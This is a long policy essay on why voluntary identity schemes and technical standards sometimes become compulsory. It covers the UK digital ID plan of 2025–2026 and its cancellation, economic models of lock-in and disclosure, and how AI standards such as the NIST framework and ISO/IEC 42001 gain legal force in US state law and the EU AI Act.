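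NO2ID, a group founded in 2004 to campaign against the identity card scheme, drew supporters from several parties, and in 2005 more than 10,000 people pledged to refuse to register. The London School of Economics estimated that the scheme would cost between £10.6 billion and £19.2 billion over ten years, while the government estimated about £5.8 billion. In 2007 the tax authority lost discs holding the child benefit records of 25 million people, which damaged trust in the state's ability to look after a register.

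Labour withdrew compulsion for citizens' cards a year before the change of government ended the scheme. Without compulsion, the card was expensive and had few uses, so cancelling it was an easy saving for the next government to announce.

### The 2025 announcement

The UK government's *New digital ID scheme to be rolled out across UK*, published on 26 September 2025, said that digital identity would be mandatory for right-to-work checks by the end of the Parliament, which can run until 2029. In these checks, employers inspect a new worker's documents to confirm that they may legally work in the country. The digital identity would be stored on people's phones and contain their name, date of birth, photograph and nationality or residency status. Nobody would have to carry it, and retired people would not need one. According to Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust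 following digital ID launch ‘fiasco’*, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that people would not be able to work in the United Kingdom without it, adding, "It's as simple as that."

Ministers presented the plan mainly as a way to stop illegal working and so discourage people from crossing the Channel in small boats. Mike Tapp, the migration minister, later told MPs about a car wash owner who had hired an illegal worker because he could not spot a fraudulent passport. A digital check would help an honest employer like him, but it would do much less about employers who knowingly hire illegal workers. Darren Jones, the minister who took over the scheme, hoped that digital records would show enforcement officers which firms were not checking. In the Home Affairs Committee's *New digital forms of ID* (2026), he gave the example of a firm with five employees and five approvals, which would need no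 visit. But a firm that pays people in cash and leaves them off its books could look just as compliant. In *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, Heloise Dunlop and Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, say that ministers never explained why employers in the shadow economy would be more diligent with a digital identity than with paper.

The plan had not appeared in Labour's manifesto, and it had no budget. The public quickly turned against it, and a parliamentary petition opposing it collected 2,984,192 signatures. According to a summary of the Home Affairs Committee's *Mandatory to manageable* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, support for digital identity fell from 53% in November 2024 to 31% in September 2025. A month before the announcement, an Ipsos survey had found 57% in favour of a national identity card scheme. The polls may have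 asked different questions, but a fall that large suggests the announcement itself put off many people who had liked the general idea.

### The retreat of January 2026

In January 2026 the government said workers could use other forms of digital proof, including a biometric passport. Newspapers called it a U-turn, and Starmer insisted that little had changed. "There will be checks, they will be digital and they will be mandatory," he told the House of Commons, as Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) reported. Both descriptions were partly right, because the government still intended to make every check digital but no longer intended to make workers hold a state-issued digital identity.

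HRreview, a trade publication for personnel managers, linked the change to public opposition and to unease among Labour MPs, who had not yet had a bill to vote on. It is also awkward to demand a British state identity from Irish citizens, who can live and work in Britain under the common travel area, and from people in Northern Ireland, who have the right to identify as British, Irish or both. Tapp admitted that the Home Office had raised this as a concern.

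Private identity companies also opposed the scheme, because a compulsory government product threatened their business. They already carried out about 5 million right-to-work checks a year. The head of their trade association said that the announcement had "poisoned the well". Opponents of the 2006 Act had no such industry on their side. With these companies in place, ministers could also keep digital checks without the government identity.

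### The consultation and people without passports

The UK government's consultation *Making public services work for you with your digital identity* (2026) opened on 10 March and described the identity as something people would "want to get, rather than something they must have". The identity's main purpose was now to make public services easier to access. The public had until 5 May to respond. A panel of about 120 people, chosen by lottery to be broadly representative, would then discuss the policy until 21 June.

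Some compulsion remained in the section on employment. The government proposed that employers could accept only evidence they could check digitally, and it named the new digital identity, British and Irish biometric passports, Irish passport cards and eVisas. At that time, British citizens could also use a birth certificate with proof of their National Insurance number. Under the proposal, a British citizen without a passport would apparently have had to buy one or get the government identity before starting a new job. According to the committee's report, 5.2% of working-age people in England and Wales have no valid passport, which is roughly two million people. Those looking for work would have found it hard to refuse the digital identity, even though it was optional in law.

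Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, told the consultation that the plan threatened to bring in "a mandatory scheme by stealth". It wanted a legal right to use non-digital identification, because otherwise a later government or a private company could insist on the app. It gave the example of Aadhaar, India's identity scheme, which the government had cited for its savings on welfare fraud. The group also objected that police would have a legal basis to search the photographs with face recognition, and that the government was considering digital identities for children as young as 13.

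Edgar Whitley of the London School of Economics warned the Home Affairs Committee in November 2025 that once a system records every right-to-work check, officials could find sensible reasons to record purchases of alcohol or cigarettes too (*Harnessing the potential of new digital forms of identification*, 2025). The committee later recommended that the government should need Parliament's approval to expand the uses of digital identity.

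### Cancellation in July 2026

The government included a Digital Access to Services Bill in the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the laws it plans to pass. On 18 July a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, who had just won the Labour leadership, said he would drop the digital ID scheme when he replaced Starmer as prime minister two days later (Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026)).

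Burnham's first junior ministerial post, at the Home Office in the 2000s, had included responsibility for identity cards. Days after Starmer's announcement, he had warned that those cards took up a great deal of attention and never materialised. His government said it would put the money for digital ID towards lower electricity bills, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). There was probably little to redirect, because ministers had never funded the scheme. The official forecaster had put its cost at £1.8 billion over three years, but ministers disputed that estimate.

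About 60 people had been working on the project, mainly on the consultation and the bill, and the technical work had not begun. Burnham stopped it "before the point of no return", in Dunlop and Rutter's words. Nobody had enrolled, so cancelling the scheme took nothing away from the public. The change of leader made the decision easier because Burnham had opposed the idea from the start and did not have to admit a mistake. The governing party had not changed, and the original mandate had gone before he arrived.

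### What is still compulsory

Employers must still make sure their workers have the right to work. Business Quarter's *Right to Work rules change for employers* (2026) reports that a revised code, in force since 1 October, sets out the checks that protect an employer from a civil penalty if a worker later turns out not to have that right. The check is therefore mostly a safe harbour in law, but few firms would do without it because the penalty can reach £60,000 per worker. In November, Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) described new legislation that extends the duty to businesses using individual subcontractors and other flexible staff.

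When Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026) reviewed the digital ID plan in July, British and Irish citizens could still choose how to prove their status. They could show a document such as a passport or birth certificate, or use a private identity company. Migrants with eVisas have to use the online system, whose faults have included showing the wrong person's photograph.

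The choice for citizens may not last. Dunlop and Rutter expected the move to digital checks to continue without a government identity. In September, Burt (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* that certified private verification was close to becoming mandatory. Private checks began as a government pilot in 2021. If ministers make them the only protected method, a little-noticed pilot will have become compulsory, while a scheme that provoked three million signatures did not.

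Some existing government systems have also become hard to avoid. Jo White, a Labour MP, told the committee that she had twice had to use GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared login, once because her husband is a company director and directors must now verify their identity. She said users were "being drawn into having to use the process, because it is the only way". She also said the company check had worked very well.

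### A voluntary phase as a way to win consent

A commentary from Bangor University argues that the 2025 plan failed because of the word "mandatory", and that a voluntary version might have saved it by first showing people its value. Whitley, who favours digital identity, told MPs that people will adopt it if it makes their lives easier. Alexander Iosad of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that has long campaigned for digital identity, told them that Estonians had come to be proud of a system that was once controversial. In a government survey, 44% of British respondents had already used some kind of digital identity service.

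British experience gives this argument only limited support. The government ran a voluntary digital identity scheme, GOV.UK Verify, from 2014 to 2023. It aimed for 25 million users by 2020 and had 3.6 million in early 2019. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Digital ID*, it missed all its original performance targets and people had trouble signing up. The Manchester identity card was also voluntary and attracted very few buyers. Both cases show that making a scheme optional does not by itself make it popular, but they do not show that a useful voluntary scheme would fail, because these two had little to offer.

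Estonia and Denmark show that people can come to like a digital identity, but they don't show that a voluntary phase persuaded them. Estonia's identity card has been compulsory in law since its introduction in 2002. Denmark requires people to receive official letters digitally unless they have an exemption, and 97% of residents over 15 use the national system, according to the consultation.

After January 2026 the British scheme was largely voluntary, and it still failed. Its failure is not a fair test of the Bangor argument, because by then many people distrusted the government's intentions. Starting with an optional identity for tax and childcare services would probably have caused less alarm, but it would have done nothing about illegal working, since people without permission to work could have declined to enrol. Ministers would have had to win support for a convenient app and then ask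 Parliament for something quite different.

Supporters can reasonably call this gradual approach sensible. A voluntary phase exposes faults while people can still opt out, and it lets a government abandon a bad product cheaply, as happened in Manchester. Labour also said openly in 2005 that its scheme would be voluntary "initially". Critics call the approach a tactic because people who accept an optional app have not agreed to need it for a job, and the alternatives may be gone by the time anyone asks them. They could point to Starmer's ministers, who, according to Dunlop and Rutter, played down compulsion after the backlash as something that might happen in the longer term.

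A legal right to use paper documents, as Big Brother Watch proposed, would make a promise to keep digital identity voluntary harder to break, because a government would have to repeal the right openly. The Lords achieved something similar in 2006 when they insisted on a second Act before general compulsion. But the right would also let people keep using forged documents, so a government that wants digital identity mainly to stop illegal working has a strong reason to refuse it.

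## Why some voluntary schemes become compulsory and others do not

By late 2026 the five schemes ranged from compulsory, like Aadhaar for much of India's welfare, to cancelled, like both British plans. Several theories could explain why the outcomes differ. Most come from economists writing about typewriters, crates of oranges or toxic chemicals, so each needs checking against these cases.

### Lock-in

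A railway gains more from a particular track gauge if its neighbours use the same one, according to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models how people choose between technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order, choose option A or B, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A person's payoff from an option is the value they personally place on it, plus r times the number of people who have already chosen it.

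Suppose everyone values their favourite option at 2 more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds r = 0.1 to an option's value. Someone who prefers B will still choose it while A leads by fewer than 20 adopters. At a lead of 20 the two options are worth the same to them, and at 21 they choose A. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead grows with each arrival.

Until one option is 21 adopters ahead, the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of coin tosses. One option eventually gets that far ahead, after 441 choices on average. If A wins on the 441st choice, it has 231 adopters and B has 210, so an option can shut out its rival with only 52% of the market. Which one wins depends on who happened to arrive early. Even if A's supporters preferred it by 4 instead of 2, B would still win about a third of the time.

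Reversing the result gets more expensive as A's lead grows. If A leads by 100, a government would have to offer people who prefer B a subsidy of more than 8 to get them to choose it. If A leads by 1,000, the subsidy would have to exceed 98. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily dislodge a locked-in technology, even if it is the worse one.

Lock-in depends on payoffs that keep rising with adoption. Arthur (1983) showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that both options can survive if the gains from adoption run out, or if adoption makes an option more expensive. He also assumed that nobody owns or promotes either option. That assumption doesn't hold for identity schemes, because a government can pay people to use its own option or abolish the rival.

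Lock-in seems better at keeping a scheme going than at making it compulsory. In the five schemes, it worked mainly through organisations that came to depend on them, such as the Indian departments that built Aadhaar into their payments and the European police forces that relied on companies' reports. Britain's 2006 identity card had no such users, so Parliament could scrap it easily. The EU's scanning exemption came back after it lapsed, but only as a voluntary scheme, and E-Verify is still not a national requirement after thirty years of renewals.

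### Disclosure that unravels

Some people join a scheme because others will think badly of them if they stay out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how strong this pressure can be among sellers who can prove the quality of their goods.

Suppose ten firms sell goods of quality 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Buyers cannot see the quality, but any firm can prove its own at no cost. If nobody proves anything, buyers assume the average, 55. The five firms with 60 or more therefore gain by disclosing. The five silent firms now average 30, so the firms with 40 and 50 disclose as well. The remaining three average 20, so the firm with 30 discloses. The firm with 20 follows, because buyers would otherwise assume 15. Every firm except the worst has now disclosed without a law requiring it, and buyers can infer the worst firm's quality from its silence.

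The legal scholar Peppet (2011) applied the idea to personal information in *Unraveling Privacy*. The American insurer Progressive offered drivers up to 25% off their premiums for fitting a device that monitored their driving. Careful drivers have the most reason to accept, and as they do, the insurer has more reason to suspect the rest. Peppet argues that giving people control over their data will not protect them, because people with good records will choose to reveal them, which puts pressure on everyone else. He also describes a plan to install iris scanners across the Mexican city of León, under which convicted criminals had to enrol and other people could choose. An executive of the company supplying the scanners, who had an interest in persuading people that resistance was pointless, said: "When you get masses of people opting-in, opting out does not help."

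Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. If proving quality costs 12 in the example above, the firms with 10, 20 and 30 all stay silent. The firm with 30 would keep 18 after paying to disclose, but gets 20 by staying silent.

It also stops if buyers do not know that a silent firm has anything to disclose, or do not hold its silence against it. Peppet cites the suggestion that most hospitals don't publish their quality ratings because patients assume their own doctors are above average. The economist Alan Mathios found that, before American law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings consistently had them and fattier ones did not. Shoppers could not tell the fattiest unlabelled dressings from those with somewhat less fat.

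Social norms can also make it acceptable to withhold information. When some American colleges let applicants withhold their scores on the SAT, an admissions test, many applicants with middling scores did so. Women and African American applicants were more likely to withhold reasonable scores, possibly because they thought the test was biased.

The DNA sweep in Truro fits the theory well. The five schemes fit it less well, because governments mostly penalised refusal and did not need to rely on suspicion of those who refused. The closest example is Jharkhand's cancellation of ration cards. An official who treats an unlinked card as fake reasons like a buyer who distrusts a seller who says nothing about the goods. This reasoning is sound only if genuine cardholders can easily prove that they are genuine, and most of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

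### What a pilot can show

A pilot's volunteers usually differ from the people who decline, so its results may not hold for the whole population. Suppose 60% of a population volunteers for an identity check, and the check fails for 2% of them but would fail for 10% of the rest, perhaps because more of the rest are elderly or have no smartphone. If the government makes the check compulsory, the failure rate will be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 5.2%. In a population of a million, that means 52,000 failures, 40,000 of them among people who had declined to take part.

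A sponsor can avoid this error by choosing areas at random and counting everyone in them, as the Andhra Pradesh trial did. Even then, a trial of an optional scheme doesn't show what happens when people have no other way to collect their money.

Another weakness of many pilots is that the sponsor has already decided what to do. In *Trying It Out* (2003), the social researcher Roger Jowell and a panel of experts reviewed the British government's pilots and identified well over 100 from the previous five years. Officials and ministers told the panel that some policies were already too firmly in place for a pilot's results to affect them. After a minister had announced a major policy, the pressure to launch it everywhere could be too strong for anyone to wait for the results.

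Pilots could also create demand. One paid teenagers to stay in education, and MPs from neighbouring constituencies wanted the same money for their own areas. Good results sometimes won over opponents, as with a pilot of information packs for home sellers. Not every pilot led to a national scheme. A trial of wage top-ups for low-paid workers without children ended after a change of government brought in ministers who preferred a minimum wage and a tax credit. Jowell recommended that governments run a pilot only if they have not already settled the policy, and that they let it finish before launching the policy nationally.

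In *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences*, Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015) studied three English pilots in health and social care, using 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. They found that officials used pilots to test whether a policy worked, but also to start introducing it, to show other areas how to do it, and to learn how to run it. These purposes conflicted. In one pilot, 13 councils gave people who needed social care a budget to spend on services of their choice, and a random draw decided who got one first. Less than a year into the programme, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that the budgets would become national policy. Council staff then had to explain to the control group why they were still withholding them. Another pilot tested remote health monitoring on more than 6,000 patients, while the health department funded a network that encouraged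 the National Health Service to invest in the equipment.

Ettelt and colleagues chose pilots with unusually thorough evaluations, so the average pilot is probably less of an experiment than these. *Policy experiments*, by Ettelt et al., also concluded that the results of three trials had only a limited effect on policy decisions. This is good evidence that governments often commit to a policy before the results arrive. It is weaker evidence about compulsion, because nobody had to accept a care budget.

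The identity schemes come closer to compulsion. Indian Railways' optional Aadhaar phase and the remaining face-matching pilots at the American border both came after a decision to make the check compulsory.

### Take-up

High take-up makes a mandate easier to introduce. In a population of a million, making a scheme compulsory imposes something new on 800,000 people if 20% have already joined, but on only 100,000 if 90% have, and those who have already joined may not notice the change. The old system also costs more per user as people leave it. A paper service with fixed costs of £10 million a year costs £12.50 per user with 800,000 users but £100 per user with 100,000, so officials can present closing it as a saving. India made biometric checks a condition of the cooking gas subsidy when almost 90% of customers had already completed one.

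The last people to join are unlikely to resemble the first. Some haven't got round to joining, but others object strongly or can't use the system. In the pilot example, the check fails five times as often for the people who stayed out. As take-up rises, a mandate affects fewer people but may place a heavier burden on each of them.

The benefit to a sponsor of compelling the last 10% of people to join depends on the scheme's purpose. If the scheme is meant to be convenient, compulsion does little except let the sponsor close the old service. But if it is meant to stop fraud or illegal work, that 10% may include most of the people the sponsor wants to catch. This was the argument for closing the manual route in Andhra Pradesh and for Britain's original 2025 plan.

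Low take-up can also lead to compulsion. Few employers used E-Verify until American governments made it a condition of contracts and business licences. The Manchester identity card also had few buyers, but that made it easy to cancel. The two schemes probably ended differently because British ministers never used their power to tie the identity register to passports.

### Forestalling

Voluntary action can also prevent a mandate by reducing the demand for a binding rule, which is called forestalling. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between polluting firms and consumers. The firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which costs them time and money. If they do, the firms lobby against them. Finally, the firms make and sell their products under whatever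 rules result.

In a simplified example, a law would give consumers benefits worth 100, and lobbying for it would cost them 60, leaving a gain of 40. If firms voluntarily provide benefits worth 41, the law would add only 59, which is less than the cost of lobbying. Consumers end up slightly better off than if they had lobbied, and firms avoid more than half of what the law would have required, as well as the cost of opposing it.

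Whether firms try to forestall a law depends on how much it would cost consumers to organise. If winning the law would cost consumers more than the 100 it is worth to them, they pose no threat and the firms can do nothing. If lobbying is very cheap, the firms may have to do so much to prevent it that they would rather fight the law. Forestalling is worthwhile for firms when the cost is somewhere in between. It is also harder when each firm hopes that the others will make the effort, so a trade association that coordinates its members makes it more likely.

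Maxwell and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, forestalling legislation leaves both sides better off than fighting over it would, although it may leave pollution further from the ideal level. They assume that firms cannot reverse their voluntary cuts, for example because they have built cleaner equipment into a factory. If a voluntary measure is only a company policy, managers can drop it once the threat of a law has passed, and consumers may then have to organise again.

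The economists' evidence comes from American data on 17 toxic chemicals that the government did not then regulate. From 1987 companies had to report their releases of these chemicals, and total releases fell by 40% by 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut these chemicals voluntarily, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42% over the next three years, compared with 22% for other reported chemicals, and the economists suggest that companies may have taken the request as a warning. The pattern fits the theory, but companies may also have been worried about customers, neighbours or investors. Other researchers found that companies' share prices fell when the first figures came out.

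Individuals can rarely prevent a mandate. The Irish pensioner had no smaller concession to offer that would have satisfied the welfare department. Companies can prevent one, and message scanning may be an example. EU governments gave up on compulsory scanning in 2025, perhaps partly because the largest companies were already scanning voluntarily, though the companies may have had different reasons for doing so.

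### How often schemes harden

There seems to be no reliable figure for how often voluntary schemes become compulsory, but there is a count of AI schemes. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University found 634 soft-law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Public bodies created 36% of them, and only about 30% publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation.

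To get a base rate, someone would have to count how many of the 634 programmes later became binding. Many are probably general statements of principle that would be hard to turn into law, and leaving those out would raise the rate. About 90% of the 634 also dated from the last three years of the survey, so they had had little time to become binding. Without such a count, people tend to overlook the hundreds of voluntary codes that did not become law.

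*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares a voluntary American scheme that became compulsory with one that did not. The first is the cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published in 2014. Officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around it in 2016. The next year a presidential order gave agencies 90 days to report how they were using it, and those that did badly risked having their technology budgets cut. Government contractors followed, and several states, including Ohio and Utah, then gave companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security met a recognised standard such as the framework.

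The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, published in 2012, also began as a voluntary code, and the administration openly hoped to make it law. But it covered companies across the economy, most of which did not depend on federal money. Making it compulsory therefore required an act of Congress, and no member of Congress sponsored the bill the administration drafted in 2015.

Liu concludes that the cybersecurity framework became compulsory for some organizations because the government controlled their budgets and contracts. The framework is still generally voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure, which supports this explanation, though two cases are too few to establish it. E-Verify also spread through contracts, without a national law requiring its use.

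### Safeguards against hardening

A sunset clause works only if lawmakers can tolerate the scheme ending. Congress has not tolerated this for E-Verify, and the European Parliament tolerated it only briefly for message scanning. In Arthur's model, a scheme becomes harder to reverse with every adopter, so a clause that expires early, before anyone depends on the scheme, should work better than one that expires after ten years. Requiring the sponsor to keep the old system running until the renewal vote would also help, because otherwise lawmakers will have to choose between renewing the scheme and having no system at all.

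A guaranteed alternative protects people more directly, and the Andhra Pradesh trial suggests it doesn't have to ruin a scheme. But an alternative required by law may still fail people if it lacks staff and money, as the one in India's Aadhaar Act did. A government could reduce this risk by setting a maximum waiting time for the alternative and publishing how long people wait.

Neither safeguard deals with the suspicion that people who refuse can face. Peppet examines several legal responses to unravelling. Forbidding employers to ask about marital status does little, because applicants with a favourable answer will volunteer it. Forbidding people to reveal information is more effective. American law does this for official bank examinations, because healthy banks would otherwise publish their results and customers would desert the rest. But a general ban on revealing information about yourself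 would be an extraordinary restriction on speech.

Peppet thinks rules against using the information are the best option. A 2008 American law bars health insurers from using genetic information. If a defendant asks, an American judge must also tell the jury not to hold the defendant's silence against them. A similar rule for identity schemes would forbid officials to treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion. It would have helped the men of Truro and would help citizens who decline a face scan at the airport. It would be difficult to enforce, because an officer who searches someone for refusing can usually give another reason. Such rules are also hard to pass. Congress considered the genetic law for more than a decade before passing it.

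### Conditions for hardening

The cases and theories suggest four conditions that make hardening more likely:

1. The sponsor controls something that people need, such as a benefit, a contract or permission to enter a country.
2. Those whom the scheme would bind cannot easily organise or vote against it.
3. Officials can impose the requirement under existing powers, without asking a legislature to vote on it openly.
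4. The alternative has closed or is getting worse.

The table applies the conditions to the five schemes, treating citizens and foreigners at the American border separately and likewise the two British plans.

| Scheme | What the sponsor could withhold | Could those affected resist? | Were existing powers enough? | Did an alternative survive? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar for welfare | Rations, subsidies | Mainly through the courts | Yes, after 2016 | In law, less so in practice | Compulsory for many benefits |
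| E-Verify | Contracts, business licences | Yes | For federal contractors | Yes, where optional | Compulsory for some employers |
| US border, foreigners | Entry | Hardly | Yes | At officers' discretion | Compulsory |
| US border, citizens | Quick boarding | Yes | Untested | Yes | Optional |
| EU message scanning | Access to the market | Yes | No | Yes | Voluntary |
| UK cards, 2006 | Passports | Yes | Yes, for passports | Yes | Repealed |
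| UK digital identity, 2025 | Permission to start a job | Yes | No | Yes | Cancelled |

In almost every case, someone controlled something that people needed, so that condition cannot explain the differences by itself. People's ability to resist explains them better, most clearly in the contrast between foreigners and citizens at the American border. The 2006 British scheme is an exception to the third condition, existing powers, because ministers had the power they needed but lost an election before using it.

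These conditions come from the same cases that the table uses, so their fit with the table proves little. A scheme that met all four conditions and was still optional ten years later would count against them, and so would one that quickly became compulsory despite well-organised opposition and a good alternative. To test the conditions, researchers would need to choose new cases before looking at the outcomes.

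### Why firms may differ

When a scheme binds firms, the second condition usually fails, because a few large companies can organise much more easily than millions of claimants can. Maxwell and colleagues set the firms' cost of organising at zero in their model for roughly this reason. A government is therefore less likely to surprise firms with a requirement and more likely to negotiate one with them.

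Some firms want a mandate. A firm that already pays for safety testing gains if its competitors must pay for it too, whereas a pensioner who has registered for an identity card gains nothing when her neighbour has to register. A firm that operates across a country may also prefer one national rule to many local ones, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce came to do over E-Verify.

Unravelling may be weaker among firms. Peppet points out that an insurer will probably notice when a customer withholds information, but that consumers notice less consistently what companies leave out. A large corporate customer or a government department buying software would notice omissions more reliably than the general public, so firms are likely to face the most pressure to disclose when their buyers are sophisticated.

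When firms adopt voluntary measures, forestalling makes a law less likely and take-up makes it more likely. Suppose five of the six leading companies in an industry adopt a voluntary safety measure. If forestalling is stronger, a law becomes less likely, because the public already has most of what it wants. If take-up is stronger, a law becomes more likely, because it would cost the five companies almost nothing and would bind the sixth. An accident could make a law more likely by raising its value to the public. In the earlier example, a law was worth 100 to the public and cost 60 to win, so voluntary measures worth just over 40 were enough to prevent it. If an accident at the sixth company raised the law's value to 150, the industry would have to offer measures worth more than 90.

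## Voluntary technical standards that acquire legal force

A technical standard is a published specification for making, testing or managing something. Some standards fix measurements, such as the size of A4 paper. Others describe how an organisation should work, such as how to look for risks and keep records. Firms can ignore a standard unless something else, such as a contract or a statute, requires them to follow it, so a standard can become compulsory without any change to its text.

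Government agencies write some standards, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in the United States. Private non-profit bodies write most of the others. They include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national bodies such as Germany's DIN, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Many of their committee members work for companies that will use the standards.

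### Four routes into law

A government can make a standard a condition of its contracts, as the United States did with E-Verify. Lawmakers can create a safe harbour, which protects firms that follow the standard without requiring them to do so. A statute can also refer to the standard directly, either by ordering firms to follow it or by presuming that those who follow it have obeyed the law.

Courts can give a voluntary standard legal weight without any legislation. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and judges and juries often look at industry standards to decide what care was reasonable. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* traces this practice through American case law. In a 2000 case about a child injured on a school playground, a South Carolina appeal court called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative". In 2012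 a federal court in Florida held that voluntary guidelines were admissible but not conclusive in a case against a cruise line.

Following a standard does not always protect a firm from liability. In 2008, the Tennessee Supreme Court allowed punitive damages against DaimlerChrysler, although the carmaker had met industry standards, because the company knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it.

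Fryc, writing for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that voluntary AI standards are becoming legal requirements in practice. That is a reasonable prediction, but the decisions on reasonable care that Fryc cites concern things such as cars and playgrounds, and none relied on an AI standard.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework became more binding through federal budgets and contracts. In 2012 the Senate rejected a bill on the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. President Obama responded in February 2013 by ordering NIST to write voluntary guidance. The framework, published a year later, grouped security work under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Congress confirmed NIST's role in a 2014 law that kept the framework explicitly voluntary.

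Liu describes how officials then used existing arrangements. Each federal agency had a chief information officer responsible for security and an inspector general who audited it every year. In 2016 officials moved the audit measures under the framework's five functions, and agencies needed no extra money or staff. Auditors were soon grading agencies on the framework, a year before a presidential order required agencies to use it. That order also made agency heads personally answerable for managing cyber risk. Like the Irish welfare department with its card, the officials had changed a scheme's status by changing how they applied existing rules.

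Contractors adopted the framework because agencies wrote it into their purchasing requirements. State safe harbours instead offer companies a legal defence. In Ohio, for example, a company sued over a data breach can defend itself by proving that its security programme conformed to the framework or another recognised standard. Most private firms, such as a retailer with no federal contracts, can still ignore the framework, though in Ohio they would lose this defence unless they conformed to another such standard.

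### Testing the purchasing explanation

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code from 2012, listed seven rights over personal data but never became law. The Obama administration's 2015 draft bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, enforce those rights. Industry said the bill would hinder innovation too much. Privacy groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws.

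Liu blames the government's lack of leverage as a buyer, since it was not Facebook's customer and did not pay for Google's computers. The comparison with the Cybersecurity Framework is reasonably fair, because Congress had also failed to pass a general cybersecurity law.

But purchasing power does not explain everything. The state safe harbours did not depend on it, and Virginia and other states have since passed privacy laws that bind companies that sell nothing to the state. A legislature can therefore make a rule binding without using its purchasing power. The 2015 bill also displeased both industry and privacy campaigners.

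The two texts also differed in how easily an auditor could use them. An auditor can check whether an agency has a list of its computers and a plan for restoring them after an attack. It is much harder to grade a company on "respect for context", one of the seven privacy rights.

The US government already buys a great deal of AI, so Liu thinks it could repeat what it did with the Cybersecurity Framework. That would reach developers that want federal contracts, but not a landlord or small lender that uses AI to choose between applicants, which are uses several states have tried to regulate.

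### AI standards in American state law

State laws mainly draw on two AI standards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, describes how an organisation should govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published later that year, sets out a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. Auditors can certify a company against the ISO standard, but NIST offers no certificate for its framework.

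The table compares the legal weight that American states and the European Union give to such standards.

| Law | How it uses standards | What a firm loses by ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Required users of high-risk AI to base a risk programme on a recognised framework, and gave firms that followed one a defence | It would have broken the law |
| Colorado, 2026 replacement | Does not mention them | Nothing under this law |
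| Texas | Gives firms that follow one a defence | The defence |
| Montana | Requires users of AI in critical infrastructure to consider them in a risk plan | It breaks the law if it has not considered them |
| California and New York | Require frontier developers to disclose how they use them | Perhaps some reputation |
| EU AI Act | Presumes that firms following approved standards comply | The presumption |

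Other states had bills pending in March 2026, when Fryc surveyed them. Washington's would presume that a company complied with the law if it followed either standard. New York's would require companies that develop or use automated decision systems to adopt a risk policy that conforms to the NIST framework or to another standard the state's attorney general names. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect AI developers from some product liability claims if they tested their systems according to industry best practices and sent the attorney general a data sheet on risks and training data.

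### Colorado's safe harbour and its removal

Colorado's 2024 law came closest to making the standards compulsory. It covered AI systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Companies using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They could show that care by running a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law required companies to adopt a recognised framework, and doing so helped them in any dispute with the attorney general.

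Governor Jared Polis signed the law but immediately joined calls to change it. The legislature failed twice to amend it and postponed it to 30 June 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Polis set up a working group in October 2025, and that the legislature adopted its proposal almost word for word. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended the group, according to Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). Polis signed the replacement in May 2026, weeks before the original law's duties were to begin.

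The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as signed, drops the safe harbour. It does not mention NIST or ISO, and no provision rewards a company for following a voluntary framework. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when they use automated technology in important decisions. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

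The replacement law drops both the duty of reasonable care and the safe harbour, since companies no longer need a way to prove that they met the duty. It now gives credit for following other binding rules. For example, a lender's notice under federal credit law can count as the notice Colorado requires.

The replacement also gives companies some of the protection that the safe harbour offered. The attorney general must usually allow them 60 days to fix a violation before suing, but not if they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030.

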